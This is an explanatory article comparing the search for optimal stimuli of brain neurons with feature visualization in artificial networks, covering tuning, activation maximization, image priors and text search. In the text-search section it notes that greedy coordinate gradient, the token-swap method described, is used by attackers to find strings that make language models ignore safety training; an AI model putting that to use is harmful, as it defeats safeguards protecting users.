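# Optimal stimuli for brain neurons and feature visualization for artificial networks

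## Neurons, network units and the search for their best stimulus

An optimal stimulus is the input that makes a single neuron respond most strongly. Neuroscientists have searched for such stimuli since at least the 1950s, reasoning that the sight or sound that excites a cell most shows what the cell does. Machine-learning researchers apply the same reasoning to artificial neural networks, the layered programs behind image classifiers and language models. They generate an image, called a feature visualization, that activates one component of the network as strongly as possible. Here, "unit" means either a single biological neuron or a single artificial neuron or channel.

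### Firing rates, receptive fields and tuning curves

Neurons signal with brief electrical impulses, or spikes, of roughly constant size. The signal varies mainly in the number of spikes per second, called the firing rate, which an electrode next to the cell can measure. Many cells fire without any stimulus. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, measured resting rates of about 0.1 to 10 spikes per second in lightly anaesthetised cats. A response is a rise or fall from the resting rate.

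A visual neuron responds to light from only part of the scene, its receptive field. Chirimuuta and Gold, in *The Embedded Neuron, the Enactive Field?*, credit the physiologist Keffer Hartline with coining the term in 1938. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, used it for the region of the retina or visual field where stimulation can influence the cell's firing. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, note that researchers also use it for the preferred stimulus, the one that draws the largest response. Keeping the term for the region avoids confusing the two.

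To obtain a tuning curve, an experimenter varies one property of the stimulus, keeps the rest fixed and plots the firing rate at each value. For many cells in the cat's visual cortex, the curve for orientation has one narrow peak. In their 1962 recordings, Hubel and Wiesel found that turning a slit of light more than 5 to 10 degrees away from the best angle usually greatly reduced or abolished the response. A unit's full tuning is how its response varies over every input it could receive, not just along one property, and nobody can measure this directly for a cell in the cortex.

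Selectivity is the degree to which a unit responds to some inputs and not to others, and researchers often measure it with a single number. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* uses an index equal to the response to one category minus the response to another, divided by the sum of the two. The index is 0 when the two responses are equal and 1 when the unit does not respond to the second category. In face-responsive regions of two macaques' brains, recording sites averaged 0.63 and 0.64 for faces against other images. A site with an index of 0.63 still responds to other images, but it responds about 4.4 times as strongly to faces.

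### Units in artificial networks

An artificial unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is a = f(w · x + b), where x is the list of inputs, w the weights, b the constant and f the function. The value a is the unit's activation, the counterpart of a neuron's firing rate. Units are arranged in layers, each taking its inputs from earlier ones, and training adjusts the weights until the network does its task. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that Barrett and colleagues give as an example, has 8 layers and 60 million parameters. Even so, a network is easier to study than a brain, because an experimenter can read every weight and record every unit at once, for any input.

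Convolutional networks are designed for images. A unit in an early layer takes its input from a small patch of the picture, so it has a receptive field in the spatial sense. The network applies the same weights at every position, so each learned pattern produces a grid of units, which researchers call a channel and usually treat as one unit. Deeper layers have larger receptive fields and more complicated preferences. Barrett and colleagues describe a progression from edges through textures to object categories, and compare it to the one along the brain's visual pathway. They add that units in the middle layers do not always have a preferred image that can be described in words.

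Transformers, the networks behind current language models, work on text cut into short pieces called tokens, with a list of numbers for each token. Their layers contain attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which process each token's list separately. In an MLP block, one set of weights expands the list into a longer one, a nonlinear function acts on each entry, and another set of weights shrinks the result to the original length. The network then adds this result to the token's existing list. The entries of the longer list are called the transformer's neurons. Each neuron has a separate activation at every token, and because attention has already mixed in the context, the activation can depend on text much earlier in the passage. A neuron's best stimulus is a passage together with the token where the activation peaks.

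### From spots of light to trigger features

Early studies of the eye relied on small spots of light. Hartline used them to sort the fibres of the frog's optic nerve into three types, which fired when light came on, when it went off, or both. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) suspected that laws found in this way "may be true and yet, in a sense, be misleading". A spot has an edge, a size and a curvature as well as a brightness, and any of these might excite the fibre. So they faced the frog towards the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere, moved many kinds of object over its surface with magnets, and recorded from single fibres. They summarised their method as finding the sort of stimulus that causes the largest activity, then finding the aspect of it that matters, so that changing everything else makes little difference.

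They identified four main types of fibre, which responded to sustained contrast, convexity, moving edges and dimming. The convexity fibres, which they were tempted to call "bug perceivers", became famous. Such a fibre fired when a small dark object, 3 degrees of visual angle or less, moved into its receptive field, and kept firing if the object stopped there. It did not respond to a straight dark edge, or to a colour photograph of grass and flowers waved in front of the eye. It fired well when the team moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

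Lettvin and colleagues named each type of fibre after the quality that excited it most, and treated its response as a measure of how much of that quality a stimulus contains. They did not try to measure full tuning numerically because, they argued, a moving pattern has too many independent properties for anyone to work through the combinations. That was reasonable in 1959, but it left each type with a name instead of a measured tuning. The names also depended heavily on the choice of stimuli. In 1953 the British physiologist Horace Barlow had proposed that the fibres responding to both onset and offset of light were fly detectors. Using a wider set of stimuli, Lettvin and colleagues classed the same fibres as moving-edge detectors and gave the bug label to another group. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, recalled that at first neither he nor Hartline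 believed much of the new account.

Hubel and Wiesel found the best stimulus for cortical cells partly by accident. According to *The life of the cortical column*, in 1958 they had spent hours on a cell in a cat's visual cortex when they slid a glass slide with a black dot into their projecting instrument and the cell fired "like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the faint moving line that the slide's edge cast on the retina, not to the dot.

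Their 1959 experiments explained this. In one cell, a 1-degree spot of light at the centre of the receptive field produced a weak response, and an 8-degree spot covering the whole field produced none. A vertical slit of light, 1 degree by 8, produced a strong response, but the same slit turned horizontally produced none. Hubel and Wiesel attributed all four results to the layout of the field, a tall strip where light excites the cell between two flanks where light inhibits it. The vertical slit fills the strip and misses the flanks, while the horizontal one covers a little of the strip and more of the flanks.

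By 1962 Hubel and Wiesel had recorded from 303 cells. For the 233 they called simple, knowing the excitatory and inhibitory regions was usually enough to predict, at least roughly, how the cell would respond to other shapes. It was not enough for the 70 complex cells. One of these did not respond to round spots of any size, and they found only by trying many shapes that it responded to a horizontal slit, more or less wherever the slit fell in the field. They could therefore explain why a simple cell's best stimulus was best, but for a complex cell they knew only which of the shapes they had tried worked best.

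In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow generalised findings of this kind into five "dogmas", which he described as speculative. He proposed that sensory systems represent the stimulus as completely as they can with as few active neurons as possible. Perception, in his account, corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as those a word symbolises. The last dogma is that a high firing rate means high certainty that the cell's "trigger feature" is present. If so, the stimulus that produces the highest rate is the clearest example of that feature, which would make an optimal stimulus highly informative.

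### Hands, faces and grandmothers

Some neurons did seem to have trigger features about as complex as the things single words name. From 1969, Charles Gross and colleagues reported neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway, that fired in response to hands. They later reported others that responded to faces. According to *'Not only faces'*, the hand cells responded to both monkey and human hands but not to objects with other shapes.

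An experimenter cannot test a cell with every object, though, and a cell that fires to a hand may be responding to only some of the hand's features. Keiji Tanaka developed a procedure to isolate such features. He showed a monkey many objects to find the one that most strongly activated the cell he was recording from. He then simplified that object's image step by step, removing a colour, a texture or a part, and kept each change only if the cell still responded as strongly. He took what remained to be the cell's critical feature, which was often a moderately complex shape with no everyday name. The result depends on the starting object, because simplifying its image cannot reveal a feature the object lacked.

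In the most quoted case, from 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and colleagues showed photographs to people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They found one neuron that fired in response to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Another fired in response to Halle Berry, as Scientific American's *One Person, One Neuron?* reported at the time. It responded to her written name as well as her picture, so no visual shape could account for it.

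Neuroscientists already called a cell like this a "grandmother cell", a name that began as a joke. Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin, of the frog experiments, told students at MIT a story about a neurosurgeon who cured Portnoy, the hero of a Philip Roth novel, of his obsession with his mother by removing several thousand "mother cells" from his brain. The neurosurgeon then moved on to grandmother cells. Gross points out in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had already proposed much the same thing seriously in 1967, under the name of gnostic units.

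The alternative is a distributed code, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each concept and each unit helps represent several. Many codes fall between these extremes. *Learning Invariant Object and Spatial View Representations in the Brain* describes face cells as having "sparse distributed tuning", meaning that a cell responds to some faces more than others and the population identifies the individual. Quian Quiroga and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of sparse coding, with relatively few cells active for each person, and not of grandmother cells. If only one cell in the brain had responded to Aniston, an electrode would almost certainly have missed it, and they could hardly rule out that the cell they recorded also responded to someone whose picture they never showed. Barrett and colleagues add that clearly tuned neurons are relatively uncommon, and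 that neurons with ambiguous tuning often carry substantial information about a task when analysed as a population. A single cell's best stimulus therefore reveals less when the code is spread over more cells.

### The same search in artificial networks, and the argument behind it

In 2009 Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues brought the search to network units. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, credit them with stating it as an optimisation problem, activation maximization:

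x* = arg max a(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation for an image x, the weights stay fixed, and x* is the image that produces the largest activation. Gradient ascent searches for x* by repeatedly changing the image in the direction that raises the activation, so the experimenter no longer needs a list of shapes to try. Neuroscientists later became able to do something similar with digital twins, which are networks that learn to predict a recorded neuron's responses. Researchers in both fields can still use the older method of searching a large collection of real images or texts for examples that strongly activate the neuron or unit.

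From the frog's optic nerve to a channel in an image classifier, the reasoning that leads from a best stimulus to a unit's role depends on four claims:

1. This input drives the unit more strongly than any other.
2. What a person sees in the input is what the unit detects.
3. That feature describes the unit's responses in general, and not only at the maximum.
4. Detecting that feature is what the unit is for.

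Each claim can be false even when the ones before it are true, so each needs its own evidence. For example, the claim to have found the strongest input depends on which stimuli were tested, and Hubel and Wiesel had been testing spots before the glass slide.

Even the stimulus that truly produces the strongest response can mislead a viewer about what caused that response. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch. A viewer can't tell from the photograph alone whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. Lettvin's group used controls to address this problem, moving their fly and photograph separately and then together.

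A label that correctly names a unit's best stimulus, such as "detects vertical edges", may still describe its responses to other stimuli badly. Chirimuuta and Gold review experiments on cells in the primary visual cortex, which are known for responding to oriented edges. If an experimenter lays a second pattern over a cell's best stimulus, at an orientation to which the cell is poorly tuned, the cell responds less than it does to the best stimulus alone. By their summary, the standard model of a simple cell as a fixed oriented filter accounts for roughly half of its response behaviour in anaesthetised animals.

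A unit's responses alone don't show what the unit is for. Lettvin and colleagues asked whether one could better describe "a system for detecting an accessible bug", but their evidence was that what excites the fibre resembles what a frog eats. Showing that the animal uses the signal requires an intervention such as ablation, which means silencing a unit to see what changes. Jörg-Peter Ewert and colleagues came closer to showing this in toads. They found that damage to a region that inhibits the midbrain's prey-selective cells impaired both the selectivity of those cells and the toad's ability to tell prey from other moving things.

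There is less evidence for human concept cells. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) reports no known case of a patient who lost only the ability to recognise one highly familiar object, and treats this as evidence against grandmother cells having any causal effect. This evidence is weak, because strokes and injuries destroy millions of cells, and losing a single cell would cause no symptoms if other cells did the same job.

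## How an optimal input is computed

The formula for activation maximization asks for the input with the largest response and puts no restriction on that input. In practice, researchers have to add one. If f(x) is a unit's response to an input x, the problem becomes:

maximise f(x) over all x with ‖x‖ = c

The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. Its length, ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of the squares of those numbers, and c is a constant the researcher chooses.

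Without a limit on input strength, there is often no best input. If a unit adds up weighted inputs, doubling every input doubles the response, so another input always gives a larger response. A neuron can't fire infinitely fast, but many visual neurons fire more as contrast rises, so an unlimited search would favour high contrast over the right pattern. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker, Sinz and their colleagues optimised images for neurons in mice. They gave all the images the same mean brightness and the same root-mean-square contrast, which is the standard deviation of the pixel values. Fixing this contrast is equivalent to fixing the length of x after subtracting the mean.

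### A linear unit

A unit with two inputs and weights (3, 4) computes f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. If only inputs of length 1 are allowed, its response equals 5 cos θ, where 5 is the length of the weight vector and θ is the angle between the input and the weights. The response reaches its maximum of 5 when the angle is zero, at the input (0.6, 0.8). For any linear unit, the best input of a fixed length is a scaled copy of the weights. This is why Hubel and Wiesel could roughly predict a simple cell's best stimulus from a map of its excitatory and inhibitory regions.

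Most units aren't linear and have no such formula. Gradient ascent finds a good input for them by repeating a few steps:

1. Start from a random input of the allowed length.
2. Compute the gradient, a list that gives, for each number in the input, how fast the response rises as that number increases.
3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the input.
4. Rescale the result to the allowed length.
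5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the response no longer rises.

For the linear unit the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Starting from (1, 0) and adding 0.1 times the gradient each time gives:

| Step | Input after rescaling | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | 3.00 |
| 1 | (0.96, 0.29) | 4.04 |
| 2 | (0.88, 0.48) | 4.56 |
| 3 | (0.80, 0.60) | 4.80 |

Further steps bring the input arbitrarily close to (0.6, 0.8). For a nonlinear unit, the gradient changes with the input, and gradient ascent can stop at a local peak that is lower than the highest one. So even in an artificial network, it doesn't guarantee finding the input that produces the strongest response.

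### A complex cell with a circle of optima

The standard model of a complex cell, the energy model, adds the squares of two linear filters:

f(x) = (u · x)² + (v · x)²

The filters u and v each have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. In a model of a visual cell, both are patches of stripes with the same orientation and width, but the stripes of v are shifted a quarter of a cycle from those of u.

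Every input x = cos θ u + sin θ v has length 1 and gives a response of cos² θ + sin² θ = 1. No input of length 1 gives a larger response, because any part of an input outside the plane of u and v adds nothing to the response. The optimal inputs therefore form a circle. Increasing θ slides the stripes across the patch, and an increase of 180° swaps light and dark.

Gradient ascent returns only one point on the circle, and the starting input determines which. The gradient is 2(u · x)u + 2(v · x)v, which is twice the part of x that lies in the plane. Each step enlarges that part, and rescaling then shrinks everything else, but the ratio of x's u component to its v component never changes. With three pixels, u = (1, 0, 0) and v = (0, 1, 0), a search that starts at (0.48, 0.36, 0.8) ends at (0.8, 0.6, 0). One that starts at (0, −0.6, 0.8) ends at (0, −1, 0). Someone who saw only one result might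 say the cell detects light stripes at an exact position, although it responds just as strongly to dark stripes there.

Running the search from several starting points would reveal this circle. When Walker and Sinz did this for mouse neurons, the images kept the same shape, and they concluded that the selected cells had few obvious invariances (changes to the image that leave the response the same). However, they had selected cells that a model with a single linear filter also predicted reasonably well. Such a model predicts energy-model cells badly, because those cells respond equally to an image and its negative, so the selection probably excluded most of them.

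Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that a unit in an artificial network responds to only one kind of image. Nguyen and colleagues report that searches from different random images often converge to similar results, even though a unit can respond to several distinct kinds. They mention a face unit in CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, that responded to both human and lion faces.

### What to maximise in a network

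In an artificial network, backpropagation computes the gradient directly. The network calculates a unit's activation through a chain of simple operations with known slopes, and backpropagation multiplies these slopes together from the unit back to the pixels. Feature visualization uses this calculation to adjust the image, whereas training uses it to adjust the weights.

The researcher still has to decide which number to maximise. For a channel, it is usually the activation summed or averaged over all positions. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) does the equivalent for these networks by combining the same entry from every patch's list.

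For an output unit that stands for a class, such as "ladybug", the optimal input can maximize either the unit's raw activation or the probability that the network derives from it. The probability is given by the softmax function, exp(aᵢ) / Σ exp(aⱼ), where aᵢ is the class's activation and the sum runs over all classes. Zhu and Cangelosi use the raw activation, because the probability can also rise when the other activations fall. For example, with two classes, activations of 10 and 9 give the first class a probability of 0.73, while activations of 2 and −5 give it 0.999.

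Nguyen and colleagues see an advantage in maximising the softmax output, because it favours features that excite one unit but not the units for similar classes. An image that maximises the raw activation for "hartebeest" will probably also excite the unit for "impala", a similar-looking antelope, and so may not show what is particular to the hartebeest unit. However, only maximising the raw activation matches the definition of an optimal stimulus.

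### Evolving images from live responses

Researchers cannot backpropagate through a living brain or show it every possible image. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) calculated that even a patch of 100 by 100 black or white pixels has about 10^3,010 possible patterns. They used a generator, a network trained on photographs that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a colour image, and searched over these codes rather than over pixels.

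The recordings came from the inferior temporal cortex of six macaques. Each experiment began with 40 codes that produced random grey textures, and the monkey saw each image for 100 milliseconds. The 10 codes whose images drew the highest firing rates went unchanged into the next generation. A genetic algorithm made another 30 by combining pairs of codes, with higher-scoring codes more likely to become parents, and then altering about a quarter of the numbers at random. Each experiment ran for up to 250 generations over one to three hours. The algorithm needs no gradient, because repeated selection moves the codes towards higher firing rates.

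The best evolved image and the best natural image drew significantly different responses in 25 of 46 experiments, and the evolved image drew the stronger response in 24 of those. In one of the few experiments where natural images drew the stronger response, the difference was 3.7% of the site's maximum rate, and the images were photographs of a masked animal-care worker whom the monkey saw daily. In *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test, comparing evolved images with reference images already chosen to excite each site, in about 250 experiments on two monkeys. At the border of the first two visual areas, V1 and V2, the evolved images did significantly better in 97% of experiments in one monkey and 89% in the other. These figures fell to 79% and 67% in V4, an intermediate area, and to 61% and 55% in inferior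 temporal cortex. The smaller advantage in later areas may partly reflect a harder search, since evolved images there also improved on their own first generation less often.

Network units can be tested on far more photographs than neurons can. Ponce and colleagues ran the same algorithm on CaffeNet without using its weights, and most of the evolved images activated their target unit more strongly than any of 1.4 million photographs. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) later used network units in place of neurons to evaluate the method more systematically, with experiments that would be impractical in animals.

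### Gradient ascent on a digital twin

The other method runs gradient ascent on a digital twin of the neuron. Walker and Sinz showed about 5,000 greyscale photographs to each of five awake mice while a microscope recorded over 2,000 neurons in V1. Overnight they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to each photograph, and it reached 77.8% of the maximum accuracy possible given the noise in the recordings. They then computed an optimised image for each of 150 neurons per mouse. On the following days they found the same neurons again and showed the mice the images.

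In one mouse, they compared these images with the best of 5,000 new photographs, masked and adjusted to match the optimised image in size, position and contrast. Of the 150 neurons, 114 responded more to the optimised image, 52 of them significantly. Eleven responded significantly more to the photograph, and the other 87 showed no significant difference. The researchers also used the twin to choose the photographs, so they may have missed a better one. The advantage was clearer over Gabor patches, the blurred-edged stripes that textbooks give as the best stimulus for V1. Against these, 93 neurons responded significantly more to the optimised image and 2 to the Gabor patch. Also in 2019, Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used a model built on AlexNet to synthesise images that drove chosen neurons in monkeys more strongly than hundreds of naturalistic images did. They also made images that strongly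 excited one recorded neuron while exciting the others comparatively little.

A twin can predict responses to any number of images without noise, whereas a live search with 250 generations of 40 images allows only 10,000 brief presentations. But if the twin wrongly predicts a huge response to some odd pattern, gradient ascent will move towards that pattern, so the resulting image must be tested in the animal. A live search doesn't have this problem because it uses the neuron's real responses, and Ponce and colleagues found that their evolved images could drive neurons harder than images optimised on network models of those neurons.

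### How image priors change the search

A limit on length or contrast restricts how strong an image is but not what it looks like. When Nguyen and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent on CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit, they got fine-grained noise that the network classified as a bell pepper. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute such results to the gradient, which often has large components at high spatial frequencies, or detail that alternates between light and dark over a few pixels. Natural images contain mostly low frequencies. Researchers therefore add an image prior, a constraint that pushes the result towards looking natural.

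**Penalties on high frequencies.** The simplest prior subtracts a penalty, so the search maximises f(x) − λR(x), where R measures how unnatural the image is and λ sets the penalty's weight. A common choice for R is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The row of pixels 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, and the row 0, 0, 1, 1 has 1, so the first row scores higher only if its response exceeds the second's by more than 2λ.

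Blurring the image slightly after every step has a similar effect. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, object that such methods also remove real high-frequency features, including edges. Another option is to smooth the gradient instead of the image. This doesn't move the peaks of f, but it changes the search's path and so can change which peak it reaches. Fine detail can still build up if the gradient keeps adding it. Walker and Sinz smoothed both, reducing the image blur as the search went on. To reduce noise further, they averaged the gradient over four separately trained copies of the twin.

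**Random shifts and rotations.** The researcher moves, turns or resizes the image at random before each step, so the search maximises the average response over all these versions. Suppose a unit has weights 1, −1, 1, −1. The input 1, −1, 1, −1 gives a response of 4, but shifting it by one pixel, with the last value wrapping round to the front, gives −4, so its average over the two positions is 0. Averaging therefore favours coarser patterns over ones that depend on exact pixel positions. The drawback is that it can miss a unit's best input, which in this example is the fine pattern.

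**Fourier parameterisation.** Any image is a sum of waves of brightness, each with a magnitude, which is the strength of the wave, and a phase, which fixes where its bright bands fall. According to Fel and colleagues, Chris Olah and colleagues introduced in 2017 the method of optimising the waves instead of the pixels:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

The list z holds one complex number for each wave, and w multiplies each number by a fixed factor that is larger for low frequencies. The inverse Fourier transform, F⁻¹, adds up the waves to make the image. Gradient ascent then adjusts z.

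The factor w leaves every image possible but changes how fast each wave grows during the search. It acts once when the gradient passes back from the image to z, and again when the change in z becomes a change in the image. In plain gradient ascent, each wave therefore grows in proportion to the square of its factor. If w is 1 divided by the frequency, a wave with ten cycles across the image grows a hundred times more slowly than a wave with one cycle, given the same gradient. Because low frequencies grow faster, the search tends to settle on a peak where they dominate the image.

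On larger networks, the method still produces images with too much energy at high frequencies. Fel and colleagues applied it to a vision transformer, making images for all 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. On average, these images had much more high-frequency energy than real photographs. They didn't see this in older networks such as VGG, for which Olah's group had used at least a dozen random transformations.

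**Fixed magnitudes.** Fel and colleagues' method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimization), fixes the magnitude of each wave at its average over natural photographs and optimises only the phases. This halves the number of values to optimise, removes the need to choose λ or w, and leaves just two random transformations, cropping and added noise. The method fixes magnitudes rather than phases because experiments show that people recognise objects mainly from phase.

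Fixing the magnitudes also satisfies the original limit on x, because the squared magnitudes determine the image's mean and contrast. But every MACO image must then contain all frequencies in their natural proportions, so it can't be a single plain grating, even if the unit responds most to one.

**Generator networks.** In 2016 Anh Nguyen and colleagues used gradient ascent on a generator's code to maximise f(G(h)), where h is the code and G(h) is the image generated from it. The gradient passes from the unit to the image, then through the generator to the code. The code has 4,096 values, while a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, the input size for CaffeNet, has 154,587. Changing one value in the code alters many pixels together, which makes whole objects easier to produce than scattered noise. The code's small size also suits live experiments, and Ponce's group used the same kind of generator.

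The search can return only images that the generator can produce. Fel and colleagues avoid generators for this reason, arguing that one can't separate the generator's contribution to the image from that of the network under study. Some of the images that Ponce and colleagues evolved had the same-shaped patch in the same place, which they traced to a fault in the generator.

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, measured how much the choice of generator matters. They ran two live searches side by side for the same site in a monkey's visual cortex. One used DeePSim, which generates texture-like images, and the other used BigGAN, which generates images of realistic objects. A search counted as successful if the firing rate rose significantly above its starting level.

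| Area | Successful with DeePSim | Successful with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferior temporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

BigGAN's images started from higher firing rates, which left less room for a rise. But the final rates support the same conclusion for V1 and V4, where DeePSim's images evoked significantly higher rates. In the inferior temporal cortex, the final rates didn't differ significantly, though the two generators' images often looked very different. At one site, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN a bird-like creature on grass, and both evoked about the same response. The two images shared a curved edge, which in BigGAN's image was the bird's neck. A researcher who had used only BigGAN might have concluded that the site detects birds.

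The starting image can also act as a prior. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) extended feature visualization to Stable Diffusion, which generates an image from noise over many steps. Without a plausible starting image, their searches collapsed into high-frequency noise on every channel they tried. They made the starting image by amplifying the feature under study while the model generated it.

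They also compared single channels with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. Mild total variation and gradient smoothing helped for the channels, but smoothing spoiled the images for the autoencoder's features. Because there is no accepted measure of interpretability, they chose the settings by looking at the images, as Walker and Sinz did for the strength of their gradient filter. This is understandable, but it lets the researcher's idea of a clear image partly influence the result.

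### Searching for text

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so setting the number of tokens is enough to limit x. But the researcher can't change a token slightly, as they can a pixel's brightness, because the vocabulary has no intermediate steps between tokens such as "cat" and "dog".

The model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and backpropagation gives a gradient for those numbers. But following the gradient leads to points that belong to no token, and the token nearest to such a point may not be the one that gives the highest response. Suppose embeddings have two numbers and the unit with weights (3, 4) reads them directly. Among points of length 1, the optimum is still (0.6, 0.8), with a response of 5. If the nearest token is at (0.3, 0.5), rounding to it gives a response of 2.9, but a token further away, at (0, 1), would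 give 4. In a real model the errors can compound, because the effect of each token depends on the others.

One way to apply gradient ascent to discrete tokens is to let each position hold a weighted mixture of tokens, optimize the weights, and gradually force each mixture towards a single token. The activation often drops when the mixtures become single tokens, because the model was not trained on mixtures.

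Another method keeps real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to suggest replacements. The estimated change in activation from swapping one token for another is the gradient multiplied by the difference between their embeddings:

change ≈ gradient · (new embedding − old embedding)

With a passage of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about a million possible single-token swaps, and one backward pass through the model can estimate the effect of them all. These estimates are rough because tokens lie far apart and the activation doesn't change in a straight line between them. The researcher therefore runs the model on a few hundred of the most promising swaps, keeps the best, and repeats. Attackers use this procedure, called greedy coordinate gradient, to find strings that make language models ignore their safety training.

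A search that swaps one token at a time can get stuck more easily than one that adjusts pixels. For example, if a neuron activates only on "York" after "New" and the search starts from "San Jose", neither "New Jose" nor "San York" activates the neuron, so no single swap looks better than any other. Keeping many candidate passages at once helps, as does starting from real passages that already activate the neuron.

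The optimized text is often gibberish, the counterpart of noise in images. The usual prior is a penalty on improbable text, which can be computed from the probability the language model assigns to each token given the previous ones. A heavier penalty gives more readable passages with lower activations. Because of these difficulties, language model researchers often search a large body of existing text for the passages that activate a neuron most, instead of synthesizing new ones.

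## How an optimised image can mislead

An optimised image depends on the unit and on the image prior, which here is a penalty for looking unnatural. Suppose a unit responds with 10 to a plain curve and 9 to a bird whose neck follows the same curve, and the penalty is 4 for the curve and 1 for the bird. The search maximises the response minus λ times the penalty. With λ = 0, the scores are 10 and 9, so the search returns the curve. With λ = 0.5, they are 8 and 8.5, so it returns the bird. A viewer who sees only the bird can't tell that the penalty decided the result.

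Chris Olah and colleagues argued in *Feature Visualization* (2017) that optimisation separates what causes a unit's response from features that merely appear alongside the cause in photographs. This is one of the main reasons for optimising images, and a strong prior can undermine it. The prior makes the image legible, but it can also bring back those accompanying features. A search with no prior comes closest to isolating the cause, but it often returns something like the noise that Nguyen and colleagues got for their "bell pepper" unit, in which a person can't see any cause.

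### Dogs in the face area

Optimised images can mislead in brain imaging studies. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small cubes of brain tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons. The fusiform face area is a brain region that responds more to faces than to other objects. When Zijin Gu and colleagues used a generator network to make images that should strongly activate this region, many of the images showed dogs.

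*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (Khosla and Wehbe, 2026) suggests that the dogs came from ImageNet, the training data for most such models, which has 120 dog breeds and no explicit category for people. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* describes the method, NeuroGen. A generator makes 100 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a model predicts the brain's response to each image, and the method keeps the classes with the best average predicted responses. It adjusts the details of the picture only after this step. If no class is a human face, the method can't select a face as the subject of the image, however strongly the region responds to faces.

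Khosla and Wehbe therefore left out the natural-image prior. They trained a separate network from scratch for each of four brain regions, using four people's fMRI responses to about 35,000 photographs. They then ran gradient ascent from random noise on the outputs that model single voxels. Nearly all the images for the face area contained face-like arrangements of small and large circles. Images for the body region contained elongated curves a little like limbs, those for the written-word region contained strokes like parts of letters, and those for a scene region contained shapes like window frames.

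They argue that a learned prior doesn't correspond to anything the brain does, so whatever it adds to the image may correlate with the response without causing it. But their own search was also constrained. Before each step, they shifted the image by up to 8 pixels, rotated it by up to 10 degrees and rescaled it by up to 20%, which favours coarse patterns over fine ones. The images are also easier to see as "face-like" for someone who already knows they belong to the face area.

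Khosla and Wehbe also repeated the search with image generators on the same networks, and they call both approaches useful. The generated pictures were easier to understand and matched each region's expected category. Agreement between the two searches is better evidence than either set of pictures alone, because two such different searches are unlikely to add the same false object.

In another experiment, they retrained the face-area network without any photographs of people, and its optimised images became concentric circles. Earlier studies had found that concentric patterns strongly activate the real face area. A natural-image prior could have hidden this result, because a generator that makes only objects could not have produced plain circles and might have turned them into an animal's eyes.

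### Drawing a sample instead of finding a peak

Other researchers try to improve the prior instead of removing it. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) guides the search with statistics of the features that real images produce, because older methods often give artefacts and repeated patterns. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) objects to hand-made priors in general. It points out that maximising f(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(f(x)) × exp(−λR(x)). The second factor is an assumption about what images look like, and it comes from the researcher, not the unit. If R is total variation, the assumption is that images are smooth, and the result can be too smooth.

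Another objection is that searching for a single peak can produce an image very unlike those that usually activate the unit. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 throws is 100 heads, yet almost no real run of throws looks like that.

Zhou and colleagues propose drawing many images from this distribution instead:

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βf(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of an image among natural images, and β sets how much the unit's response counts. Of all distributions with the same average response, this one is closest to the distribution of natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For example, suppose 90% of photographs give a unit a response of 0, 9% show a tennis court and give 2, and 1% show a tennis ball and give 5. At β = 1, courts make up 22% of the sample and balls 49%. At β = 2, courts make up 2% and balls 97%.

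This example simplifies a finding from DINOv3, a vision model from Meta. Images to which one feature responded less strongly showed green surfaces and court lines, often without a ball. Images to which it responded more strongly consistently showed a ball, in more varied surroundings, so a single image from the top of the range would have left out the court.

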